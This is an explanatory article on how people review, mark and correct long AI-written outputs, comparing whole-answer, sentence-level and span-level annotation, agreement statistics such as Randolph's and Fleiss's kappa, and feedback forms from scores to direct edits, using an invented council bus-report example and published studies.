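# Human annotation and correction of long AI outputs

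## How a reviewer's comments become a revised answer

In human annotation and correction of AI outputs, a person reads what an AI model has written, marks what is wrong, and sends the marks back so that the model can revise the text. The output may be an answer, a research report, a plan or a computer program. The person is called a reviewer, or an annotator when a company pays for the judgements as data. A reviewer can mark a span (any continuous stretch of text, from one word to several paragraphs), write a comment that leaves the change to the model, or edit the text directly.

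A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, predicting what comes next from everything written so far. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, which sets its internal numbers, called weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights through further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a kind of fine-tuning. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

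A comment on a draft only adds to the text that the model works from, so it can improve the next version of that draft and nothing else. The next person who asks the same question will usually get the same mistake, unless somebody has since added the comment to a training set.

### An invented report with four faults

Suppose a town council officer asks a model for a 1,200-word report on whether to replace the town's forty diesel buses with electric ones, and attaches the council's cost estimates. The report is well written and mostly sound, but it has four faults.

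| Fault | In the report | The trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | Rewiring the depot costs £1.2 million | The attached estimate is £2.1 million |
| Citation that does not support its claim | Electric buses halve maintenance costs, with a link to a study | The study is real, but it measured only fuel costs |
| Missing risk | Nothing about winter | Cold weather shortens battery range, and the longest route may be too long |
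| Overlong opening | 300 words on the history of climate policy | Councillors need the recommendation first |

These problems call for different kinds of work. The officer can catch the wrong figure by looking at the attachment, but has to read the study to catch the bad citation. The missing risk leaves no wrong passage to mark, and the opening contains no false statements.

### From draft to checked revision

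The process starts with the model's draft, and some faults can be traced to earlier steps in producing it. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation errors through three open-source research systems. In such systems, one component searches the web and condenses what it finds, another writes notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports entered at the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of those were statements that the orchestrator's material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. These shares are approximate because a model assigned the labels, and it matched human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences. The bus report's maintenance claim could well have begun as an accurate note on one study and lost the right link when the orchestrator assembled the report.

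Next, the officer reads the report, marks passages and explains each mark in a comment. The comment on the depot cost might be "use £2.1 million, from the attached estimate", and the one on the opening might be "cut this to two sentences". The winter risk needs a comment too, but the officer has to attach it to a nearby passage or to the report as a whole.

The interface then has to give the model what it needs to revise the draft, normally the original request, the draft itself, the marked passages and the comments. In an ordinary chat window, the user has to do this. *Look Before You Prompt, and After* (2026), a study of technical writers who draft software tutorials with language models, found that the writers had to describe each change in words or paste the passage back in. In long chats, they had trouble keeping track of the parts they meant to reuse. Other products work more like a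 shared document. In Antigravity, Google's platform for AI agents that write software, users can comment directly on an agent's plans, task lists and screenshots, and the agent takes in the comments without stopping work (Google, 2025).

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much a comment helps a model revise an answer. They planted faults in a strong model's answers to 500 hard prompts, four versions of each, and asked two other models to improve the answers with and without a comment on the fault. The larger model repaired 95.6% with the comment and 86.3% without it, while the smaller one repaired 77.9% and 42.7%. So a capable model can often find a planted fault when it is only asked for a better version, and the comment helps with the faults it would otherwise miss. Without a comment, though, a model can't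 be expected to work out a fact like the length of the town's longest bus route.

Last, someone checks the new version. Asking an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person) which version is better seems to be a poor substitute for going through the comments and checking what happened to each. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the 205 cases in which the larger model had fixed the planted fault with the comment but not without it, and asked a still stronger model which of the two revisions was better overall. It chose the repaired one 54.6% of the time.

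A correction therefore depends on five conditions:

1. The reviewer notices the fault.
2. The comment makes clear what should change.
3. The model makes that change.
4. The parts that were right before stay right.
5. Someone checks the result.

If each of the first four steps succeeded nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones had, about two corrections in three would get through all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). These rates are only illustrative, but they show how a process made of fairly reliable steps can still fail often. Checking can catch an earlier failure, since an officer who sees that the report still puts the depot at £1.2 million can send it back through the process. Without the check, the councillors receive the old figure in a report marked "revised".

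### Three purposes of review

People review AI outputs to fix the output at hand, to measure how good a system is, or to produce training data. The same review can look good for one purpose and bad for another.

The officer who wants the bus report fixed can ignore a clumsy sentence that no councillor will care about and insist on things that no other town would want. This makes such comments awkward as training data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe, then says it should be vegan. The complaint is fair, but a model trained on it might give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. They used a model to sort critical remarks from real conversations, and it classified 47.9% as ones that should apply to all users asking the same question. A human annotator checked 165 of the model's classifications and marked 86.1% as correct.

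Measurement requires reviewers to work independently and apply the same standard to every report. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 200 long Chinese research reports, each scored separately by three experts from 0 to 100 on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. The experts' agreement was 68.44%, and the average of their scores became the reference. A bus report scored this way might get 64 for comprehensiveness even if it omitted winter. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts rank unlabelled work by people and by models and justify their choices in writing. The justifications helped to explain why models lost, but no model had the chance to revise its work in response.

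For training data, comments have to apply beyond a single case, and annotators have to follow a shared procedure even where their own taste differs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, recruited more than 7,000 annotators. Three to five people commented on each answer. Each comment was two to ten sentences long and opened with a fixed phrase about how helpful the answer was. The team kept the three annotators whose ratings agreed most and passed their comments to a separate pool of editors. Early on, many editors ignored the comments and changed what they disliked. Such an edit might well improve the bus report, but as a training example it would teach a model to disregard its reviewer. The team later used these edits as examples of what to avoid.

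Researchers disagree about whether users' everyday remarks can serve as training data. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of such remarks improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute much of the poor result to LLM judges that fail to recognise real repairs. Their own experiments revised single answers and did not train a model, so they are stronger evidence that the remarks help fix an output than that they help with training.

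### Why length matters

A long answer is rarely good or bad throughout. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers in which annotators marked the false passages, found more than one separate error in only 22.1% of the faulty answers. The rest had a single false passage, often in otherwise plausible text. An error may also be a contradiction with a distant passage, which a reviewer will miss by looking only at the contradictory sentence. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), which examined long stories written by models, contradictions clustered 40–60% of the way through, while the facts they contradicted were mostly in the first third.

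Reviewing also takes time. Adults in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* read silently at 252 words a minute. At that rate, reading the bus report takes nearly five minutes, before any checking. Comparing two long answers takes even longer, because the annotator has to read both, remember them, and go back and forth to find the parts that correspond, as Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *DxHF*.

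Patwardhan and colleagues timed professional review. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work, on tasks that took a professional 404 minutes to do from scratch. If the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task whenever it falls short, the expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the time to do the task by hand, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough (they used the rate at which it beat a professional's). For GPT-5, with w at 39%, this comes to about 360 minutes, a saving of some 11%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, made the expert slower than working alone. Newer models will have a higher w, but that does nothing to R, and even a model that never fell short could speed the expert up only about 3.7 times. The formula also assumes that an expert who is dissatisfied starts over. Sending back four comments on a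 mostly sound report ought to cost far less, and that is the practical case for targeted correction.

Reviewers spend much of their time checking facts, because false claims seldom stand out in the text. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, note that checking one claim in a research report can take hours and that a report may contain hundreds. They found that even specialists often misjudge such claims. Citations help less than they seem to. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites tests in which the linked page supported the claim 78% to 94% of the time, depending on the system, and found that 3–13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. Huang and colleagues add that a source may support a claim but be out of date, and that many claims have no citation.

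Readers may also check an AI output less carefully when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude and found that users refined earlier work in 85.7% of them, though the sample included only conversations with several exchanges. When Claude had produced a document, code or another finished piece, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. The data are correlational, and some people will have checked the work outside the chat.

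An overall score is little use for revising a long answer. Wang and colleagues point out that a low mark for factual correctness does not show where the mistakes are, especially when the answer runs to thousands of words. For example, a score of 6 out of 10 on a bus report gives the model no indication of whether to revise the depot figure or the timetable.

### Early history, 2021–2022

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) found that an annotator needed over 12 hours to read a novel and another hour to summarise it. So they cut each book into chunks, had a model summarise each chunk, then had it summarise the joined summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. Annotators judged each summary only against the chunk or joined summaries it was based on, which took minutes, and anyone who doubted a statement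 could trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original text.

The model could misread a passage when it lacked the surrounding text, which is still a risk for anyone who reviews in pieces. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Small errors also accumulated as summaries of parts were combined, and summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries of parts.

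InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made ranking whole answers the standard method. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. This was an efficient way to collect data, since ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. They used the pairs to train a reward model, the "second model" of RLHF, which gives each answer a number r. Training adjusts these numbers so that 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) approaches the probability that annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The researchers instructed the contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

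Training on rankings worked well. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But a ranking doesn't identify which sentence made an answer worse. Wu and colleagues had already tried to collect that information by asking annotators to highlight inaccurate or incoherent passages. Training on the highlights did not help their reward models, though they called the attempt very exploratory. Later researchers used marked passages again.

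Later work, such as *HelpSteer3*, collected written feedback on a large scale. Even there, the answers people edited averaged about 1,640 characters, less than a quarter of the length of the bus report.

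## Judging the whole answer, each sentence or chosen passages

A reviewer can give one verdict on a whole answer, judge every sentence, or mark only chosen passages. The size of the unit judged, called granularity, limits which faults the review can record. A reviewer would record the four faults in the bus report differently under each method.

| Fault | Whole answer | Each sentence | Chosen passages |
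|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong depot figure | May lower the score, but has no location | One sentence gets a low rating | The officer marks "£1.2 million" |
| Citation that does not support its claim | May lower the score, but has no location | One sentence gets a low rating | The officer marks the claim and its link |
| Missing winter risk | May lower the score | No sentence to rate | No passage to mark, unless there is a special tag for omissions |
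| Overlong opening | May lower the score | Every sentence may pass | The officer can mark all 300 words, but only after comparing them with the rest |

When reviewers mark only chosen passages, an unmarked sentence may be right, unread, or wrong in a way nobody thought worth mentioning. Having to rate every sentence at least makes reviewers look at the ones they pass.

Annotators who rate each sentence can also miss problems, such as contradictions between distant passages. A single sentence can contain several things to judge, and *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of how people label evaluative language, found low agreement when annotators focused on different parts of the same sentence. Smaller units help with this, and some interfaces split an answer into single claims to make it easier to read, but more units take more work to annotate.

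### Medical answers rated both ways

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared whole-answer and sentence-by-sentence rating of medical advice in *CQA-EVAL*. They took 100 questions that patients had asked an online health service, each with a physician's answer, and had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B answer the same questions. Six other physicians rated the 300 answers both ways at different points in the study, with three physicians rating each answer. They used a five-point scale to rate whether the answer was correct, was relevant to the question, and told the patient about risks. For the sentence ratings, they saw the full answer with one sentence highlighted, and judged up to six randomly chosen sentences.

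The researchers analyzed the sentence ratings in two ways. One kept each sentence separate and reduced the scale to three points. The other combined the sentence ratings into a yes-or-no rating of the whole answer. One incorrect sentence made the answer incorrect, but one relevant sentence made it relevant, and likewise for risks. The table shows agreement between physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected if they picked categories at random.

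| Quality | Whole answer | By sentence, two ways of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues think the result depends on where the evidence lies. A reader can often check a factual claim, such as the depot figure, within one sentence. Relevance depends on how the parts fit together, as with the overlong opening. To judge whether an answer communicates risks, a physician has to think about what it should have contained, and neither method made that easy. Noticing the missing winter risk is difficult for the same reason.

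Rating by sentence took an average of 459.8 seconds per answer, against 239.3 seconds for rating the whole answer. In a survey at the end, the physicians said rating by sentence was more mentally demanding (4.5 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale) and took more effort (4.83 against 4.0). But they also found it less frustrating (1.5 against 2.5) and felt slightly more successful at it. With only six respondents, these differences are weak evidence. The physicians were about equally confident in both kinds of rating.

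Granularity also changed which answers scored best. The physician-written answers averaged 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when raters judged them whole and 0.99 when they judged them sentence by sentence. GPT-4's answers rose only from 0.92 to 0.98. The physician-written answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length for correctness.

These answers were all short, averaging 106 tokens for the physicians, 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. A token is a word or part of a word, and 170 tokens make roughly 130 English words, about a ninth of the length of the bus report. At the physicians' pace of at least 77 seconds a sentence, a 60-sentence report would take at least 77 minutes to rate. The study can't show whether reviewers would stay attentive for that many sentences.

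### What an agreement score leaves out

Reviewers who choose at random will sometimes match, so researchers usually correct agreement for chance. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that a random reviewer picks each of k categories equally often:

κ = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 sentences as right or wrong. They agree on 92, calling 90 right and 2 wrong, so their observed agreement is 0.92. With two possible labels (k = 2), κ = (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

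Fleiss's kappa, another common statistic, estimates chance agreement from how often the reviewers used each category. In this example, 94% of all their verdicts were "right", so random verdicts in the same proportions would match 0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 88.7% of the time. This gives κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29. The same 200 verdicts score 0.84 on Randolph's kappa and 0.29 on Fleiss's, so a Randolph score from one study isn't directly comparable with a Fleiss score from another.

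Both numbers can mislead. *MARCH* (2025), which had people grade long answers, got a low Fleiss's kappa on overall quality even though nearly all the annotators had chosen "yes". It attributes the low score to the lopsided categories and not to real disagreement. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, used a statistic that, like Randolph's, fixes the level of chance agreement in advance, because their sets of samples contained errors at very different rates. But the low score in the example does reflect real disagreement. Of the ten sentences that at least one reviewer objected to, both objected to only two. Those ten matter to anyone who wants to fix the text, but Randolph's kappa is high because of the 90 sentences that neither reviewer objected to.

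In CQA-Eval, the sentence-level correctness score averaged about 0.97 across the three sources. If that means 97% of the verdicts were favourable, physicians who each marked a random 3% of sentences unfavourable would still agree about 94% of the time. Their Randolph's kappa would be 0.88 with two categories or 0.91 with three, about what the real physicians got. The real physicians were surely not guessing, but their kappa is not evidence that they objected to the same sentences.

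Bologna and colleagues also had each physician rate six answers again. On correctness, the physicians matched their own earlier ratings 97.2% of the time when rating whole answers and 86.4% when rating each sentence. Six answers are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason not to treat the higher agreement between physicians as proof that each of them judged more reliably.

### Long summaries, and rating only a sample

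The case for smaller units goes back to Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*. They looked at 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the summaries. They then compared two ways of judging whether a summary was faithful to its source. They used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers, and most of the summaries were a little over 200 words long. In one method, annotators scored the whole summary. In the other, they judged each clause faithful or not, and the score was the share of clauses that passed.

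On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation of annotators' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the ordinary biomedical summaries. But CQA-Eval later found that rating individual sentences reduced agreement on relevance. Part of the improvement in LongEval may also come from averaging. Two annotators can each reject two completely different clauses out of 20 and both give the summary 90. Their scores match, but a model that received their marks would get contradictory feedback. The average also gives every clause the same weight, so a trivial date counts as much as the cost of the depot.

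Both teams tried to save time by having annotators rate only some of the clauses or sentences. Krishna and colleagues found that scores from a random half of the clauses ranked summaries much as scores from all of them did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. But the spread between annotators rose by 30–40%, and on the biomedical summaries, whole-summary scores were more consistent than clause-based scores when annotators rated 30% of the clauses or fewer. In CQA-Eval, ratings of three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings of six, and rating three took about as long as rating the whole answer. The physicians' three-sentence ratings varied less than whole-answer ratings on correctness and risks, but slightly more on relevance.

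Sampling works for measuring a system over many answers, but not for fixing a single answer. If the bus report has 60 sentences, a random three will include the depot figure only one time in 20. Krishna and colleagues warned that partial rating may miss problems in summaries with very few errors, though they said the summaries of the time had plenty. Partial rating is much less suited to an otherwise sound report with one false passage.

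### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have tested the third method, marking chosen passages, in the most detail. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators highlight each error and label its type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and its severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted MQM to compare translation systems. They gave 5 penalty points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a segment (usually a sentence or paragraph) too garbled to analyse. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and 5 gave the best balance between keeping rankings stable and telling systems apart.

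MQM is slow and needs specialists. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler method in *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), which drops the error types. Annotators mark each error as major or minor, use a special tag for anything missing, and then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. The score lets them express what the marks leave out. On English-to-German translations, the typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. The MQM specialists also earned twice the hourly wage.

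ESA also produced higher agreement between two separate groups of annotators. Their scores had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for MQM, although this comparison is uneven because the two MQM groups used different software. But ESA annotators marked fewer of the known errors. Kocmi and colleagues had replaced parts of some translations with random words to check that annotators were paying attention, and MQM annotators marked this nonsense 76% of the time, compared with 56% for ESA annotators. Many ESA annotators seem to have noticed the nonsense without marking it, since they gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases. Those scores are good enough for ranking systems, but not for revising a translation, which requires knowing where the errors are.

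In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked several translations of the same text side by side. With three on the screen instead of one, they took 53.7 seconds per segment instead of 77.8, and the average gap between two translators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. They also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. They may have made fewer doubtful marks or missed more real errors, and the agreement figures don't show which.

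Who annotates may matter more than which method they use. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) re-annotated English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation, where the original annotators had used ESA. One new group also used ESA but had to meet stricter language requirements. A second group, of 13 professional translators, used the team's own method, RATE, which has ten main error types and five severity levels.

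| Annotators | Method | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference annotators | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house annotators | ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The first two groups used nearly the same procedure, so most of the fivefold difference in errors must come from the people and the time they took. The third group differed in both people and method, and Popov and colleagues could not afford to have the same people try every method.

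### Why reviewers mark different passages

In the studies above, agreement between reviewers rose for some qualities and fell for others when they marked smaller units, and it could rise while reviewers found fewer errors. The studies therefore don't support a general rule that finer marking is better because it increases agreement. When reviewers choose their own passages, agreement is often modest. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) measured MQM agreement at 0.32 by segment and 0.56 by span, using a different statistic for each. But low agreement doesn't show that the marks are bad, because it can have at least four different causes.

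Some disagreement between annotators is only about where a fault begins and ends. Annotators who choose their own spans have to decide this as well as whether there is a fault, as *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. In one of Mickus and colleagues' samples, a model described a black sheep grazing, and three annotators all labelled the description as invented. One marked four fragments, another marked two longer stretches, and the third marked the entire answer. For each pair of annotators, the text both marked was only 54–66% of the text either marked. In *MisSpans* (2026), annotators marked the false parts of news stories, and agreement was much higher when any overlap counted as a match than when the spans had to be identical. The looser rule is usually right for revising an answer, because a model can fix a wrong figure whether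 the annotator marks the number or the whole sentence.

Other disagreements come from reviewers missing errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators existing error marks to correct, without saying who had made them. Translators who got their own marks back left 81–83% of them unchanged and deleted only 10–11%. But they also marked errors they had missed the first time, equal to 30–41% of the original number.

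Missed errors don't seem to explain all the disagreement, however. Riley and colleagues measured how much the characters marked by two translators overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.31–0.35 after the first pass and only 0.36–0.39 after both sets of marks had gone through a second pass. Either a second pass still misses many errors, or much of the remaining disagreement has another cause.

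Annotators may disagree because of taste or interpretation. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025) had two experts mark fallacies in 1,440 Italian social media posts. After each of five rounds, the experts discussed their differences and corrected slips, but kept disagreements where both readings were justifiable. The work took about 380 hours. Even after discussion, agreement on spans stayed between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

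Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, asked annotators to classify their own disagreements about what 47 Reddit comments implied. The annotators had all given the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. Once they had corrected errors and accepted some differing answers as equally right, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were differences of interpretation. Posts that argue or insult probably leave more room for interpretation than factual reports do, so these proportions may not apply to factual reports, though they could well apply to complaints about tone, emphasis or length.

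Finally, reviewers may disagree because they weren't asked to mark everything. Freitag and colleagues limited annotators to the five worst errors in a segment, so two people could see the same eight errors in a bad segment and submit different lists. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who seemed to read texts very differently from the others, largely because that person had left most items unlabelled. A council officer who comments on a draft has even less obligation to mark everything. Incomplete marking may also have affected the span agreement that CH-Wang and colleagues found in marks collected for training models.

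More time or a second reader may help catch missed errors. Differences of taste call for keeping both opinions or asking the person who will use the report. If marking was partial, the main danger is treating unmarked text as approved.

### A design that would tell these apart

An ordinary agreement study can't separate mistakes from legitimate differences in reading, because it records only who marked what. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled how two sentences relate and explained their labels. In a second round, they saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense. A label that an annotator later rejects as their own reading was probably a mistake, while one that its author and others accept is more likely to be legitimate.

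The same idea would work for long AI outputs. Reviewers would mark a report and give a reason for each mark. In the second round, they would see everyone's marks and respond to each one they had not made.

| Response to another reviewer's mark | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It is a fault, and I missed it | Missed error |
| I noticed it but did not think it worth marking | Partial marking |
| I marked the same fault in a different place | Different boundaries |
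| It is not a fault, and the person who marked it now agrees | Mistaken mark |
| It is not a fault, but the person who marked it stands by it | Different taste, or a factual dispute that needs checking |

People don't always remember what they noticed, so the study should also vary the instructions. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, would mark every fault they could find and confirm which paragraphs had none. The other half would mark only what they wanted changed. If agreement is clearly higher in the first group, partial marking explains part of the gap.

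A second round may also lead reviewers to accept marks just because they are there. Riley and colleagues tested for this by adding false marks to passages where none of three earlier annotators had found an error. The translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in English-to-German ones, and one translator left 78.8%. Including a few false marks in the second round would show how far to trust the reviewers' answers. The report should also contain some planted faults, because two reviewers can agree when both have overlooked a fault, such as the depot figure.

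## Scores, written comments and direct edits

A reviewer who finds a fault can respond with a score, a ranking, a category label, a written comment or a direct edit. A score is a number on a fixed scale, and a ranking orders several answers to the same request. A category label names the type of fault and usually goes with a marked passage. A reviewer who writes a comment leaves the rewriting to someone else, while one who makes a direct edit changes the text.

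The council officer could report the wrong depot figure and the missing winter risk in any of these ways.

| Form | Wrong depot figure | Missing winter risk |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 out of 10 for accuracy | 5 out of 10 for completeness |
| Ranking | Puts this report below one that gives £2.1 million | Puts this report below one that covers winter |
| Category label | Marks "£1.2 million" as a factual error | Labels the report, or a nearby paragraph, as having an omission |
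| Comment | "The attached estimate is £2.1 million. Correct this and any totals that depend on it." | "Say whether the buses can finish the longest route in freezing weather." |
| Direct edit | Replaces "£1.2 million" with "£2.1 million" | Writes a paragraph on winter range and inserts it |

The first three forms restrict the officer to a fixed set of responses. A five-point score has five possible values and a ranking of four reports has 24 possible orders, so neither can include the figure £2.1 million. A comment or an edit can contain anything the officer knows, but the officer has to write it.

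A score takes the least effort, since a reviewer who has read the answer only has to pick a number. But the number depends heavily on the reviewer. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 professional writers edited AI-written paragraphs and then scored the original and edited versions of each from 1 to 10. One writer's median score for the unedited paragraphs was 7 and another's was 2, so the researchers had to rescale everyone's scores before comparing them.

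Ranking avoids that problem but requires more reading. In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed three annotators on 21 requests to describe an image. Ranking four answers took a median of 336 seconds, while editing one answer by hand until it was good enough to train on took 681. The means were much closer, at 684 and 711 seconds, because ranking was very slow on some difficult requests. For 10 of the 21 requests, none of the four answers was good enough. If every draft of the bus report omits winter, ranking them won't give the officer anything about winter to show the councillors.

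Labels are more specific, but reviewers who object to the same words may label them differently. Three of the writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study edited the same 50 paragraphs and assigned each fault to one of seven categories. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the passages they marked was 0.57. It fell to 0.23 when the category had to match as well. For example, all three objected to a narrator's description of "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but they gave it two different labels, both reasonable. Two writers called it a cliché; one shortened it to "The numbers stared back", and the other wrote a new image to replace it. The third called it unnecessary exposition and deleted it.

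### Comments that someone else carries out

A comment improves a text only if whoever revises the text acts on it. *HelpSteer3*, a collection of comments and edits from more than 7,000 annotators, provides the clearest evidence that people often fail to do so.

Each comment was 50–250 words long and began with a fixed phrase rating the answer as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, so it contained a score as well as an explanation. The annotators could look facts up online but could not use language models. Each annotator saw two answers to the same request before finalising any comments, which helped keep them from being too harsh about small faults.

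Wang and colleagues used up to five annotators and kept only the three who agreed most, because in early samples an annotator whose rating was far from the others' had usually made a mistake. They kept three comments rather than one because people who agree on how good an answer is may notice different faults. But selecting by agreement can discard a useful comment, such as when four readers call the bus report perfectly helpful and a fifth marks it down for omitting winter.

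Answers that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful or not helpful were also excluded, because the first group had nothing worth changing and the second needed rewriting from scratch. The collection has comments on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461, but little about how people repair a really bad draft.

The editors who ignored the comments in the early rounds did so because they disagreed with them. Wang and colleagues inspected samples of these disagreements and found that the commenters were right more often. They suspect the division of work was the cause, because an editor who accepts a serious criticism has to fix the problem, while the commenter who raised it does not. The length of the edits fits this explanation, since deleting text is easier than writing it. Edits that ignored the comments shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, and edits that followed them lengthened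 the answers by about 33.

One of their examples is an answer about "tourism marriage" (a wedding held at a holiday destination). A commenter said that the list item on "unique experiences" was unnecessary. The good edit removed that item and changed nothing else. The bad edit also removed it, but dropped an item on the local economy and added a remark about vendors' prices and a final paragraph on getting legally married at home. Nobody had asked for those extra changes, though some readers might prefer that version. If a report were edited this way, an officer who had already checked the rest of it would have to check it again.

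Wang and colleagues then trained one model to write comments and another to revise answers in response. At first, they trained the editing model only to imitate human edits, and it returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear faults. The researchers think this happened because human editors keep most of an answer, so a model can match most of the words in its training examples by copying the original. To fix this, they trained a reward model on pairs in which the better text was a good edit and the worse one was either an edit that ignored the comments or an unchanged copy. The editing model stopped copying answers after reinforcement learning with that reward model.

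They tested the result on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests for which an LLM judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. One round of comments and edits raised an Nvidia model's score from 85.0 to 87.0, although the margins of error overlap. The full system wrote eight drafts for each request and revised each one using about 16 useful comments, and another model chose the best result. This system scored 92.7, ahead of DeepSeek R1 (92.3) and OpenAI's o1-preview (90.4) as of 5 March 2025. Newer models have long since overtaken both. In a small check, human annotators rated the full system's answer better on 16 requests, worse on 7 and about the same on 21.

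A model wrote all the comments in these tests, so the scores don't directly measure how useful human comments are, but they give some idea of whether an editor needs comments at all. Wang and colleagues trained a second editing model in the same way but without comments. Before the reinforcement learning, it scored 84.5 on Arena Hard and the version with comments scored 86.4. The unedited answers scored 85.0. On AlpacaEval, a set of easier requests, the model without comments scored higher than the one with them, 67.4 against 64.4. The differences on Arena Hard are small, but they are consistent with Don-Yehiya and colleagues' finding that comments mainly help with faults a model would otherwise miss.

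### What professionals change when they edit

With a direct edit, nobody has to interpret a request. The edits also record what people really object to, which varies a lot between kinds of text.

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied what writers dislike in AI prose. They first had eight writers edit 200 paragraphs and describe each fault in their own words, then merged the 50 resulting labels into seven categories. Next, 18 writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction by three 2024 models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The paragraphs averaged 205 words.

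Awkward word choice or phrasing was the most common category, with 28% of the edits. Poor sentence structure accounted for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The remaining edits dealt almost entirely with overly ornate prose, a lack of specific detail, and shifts in tense. Only ten edits fitted none of the seven categories. The proportions were much the same for all three models. The writers replaced text with something of similar length in 74% of cases, made large deletions in 18% and made large insertions in 8%.

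This kind of editing is slow. A writer took about three hours to edit a batch of 25 paragraphs and was paid $100, or roughly seven minutes and $4 per paragraph. At that rate, the bus report would take about 42 minutes and cost $23, though a council report needs less polish than a short story.

Writers' own edits produced better prose than a model's rewrites of the same marked passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave each model the passages a writer had marked, with 25 examples of how writers had fixed the same type of fault, and asked it to rewrite the passages. Writers then ranked three versions of each paragraph without knowing which was which. The writer's edit had an average rank of 1.53, the model's 1.99 and the unedited paragraph 2.47. The model's average rank was also 1.99 when it had to find the faults itself, so the models fell short more in rewriting the passages than in finding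 them.

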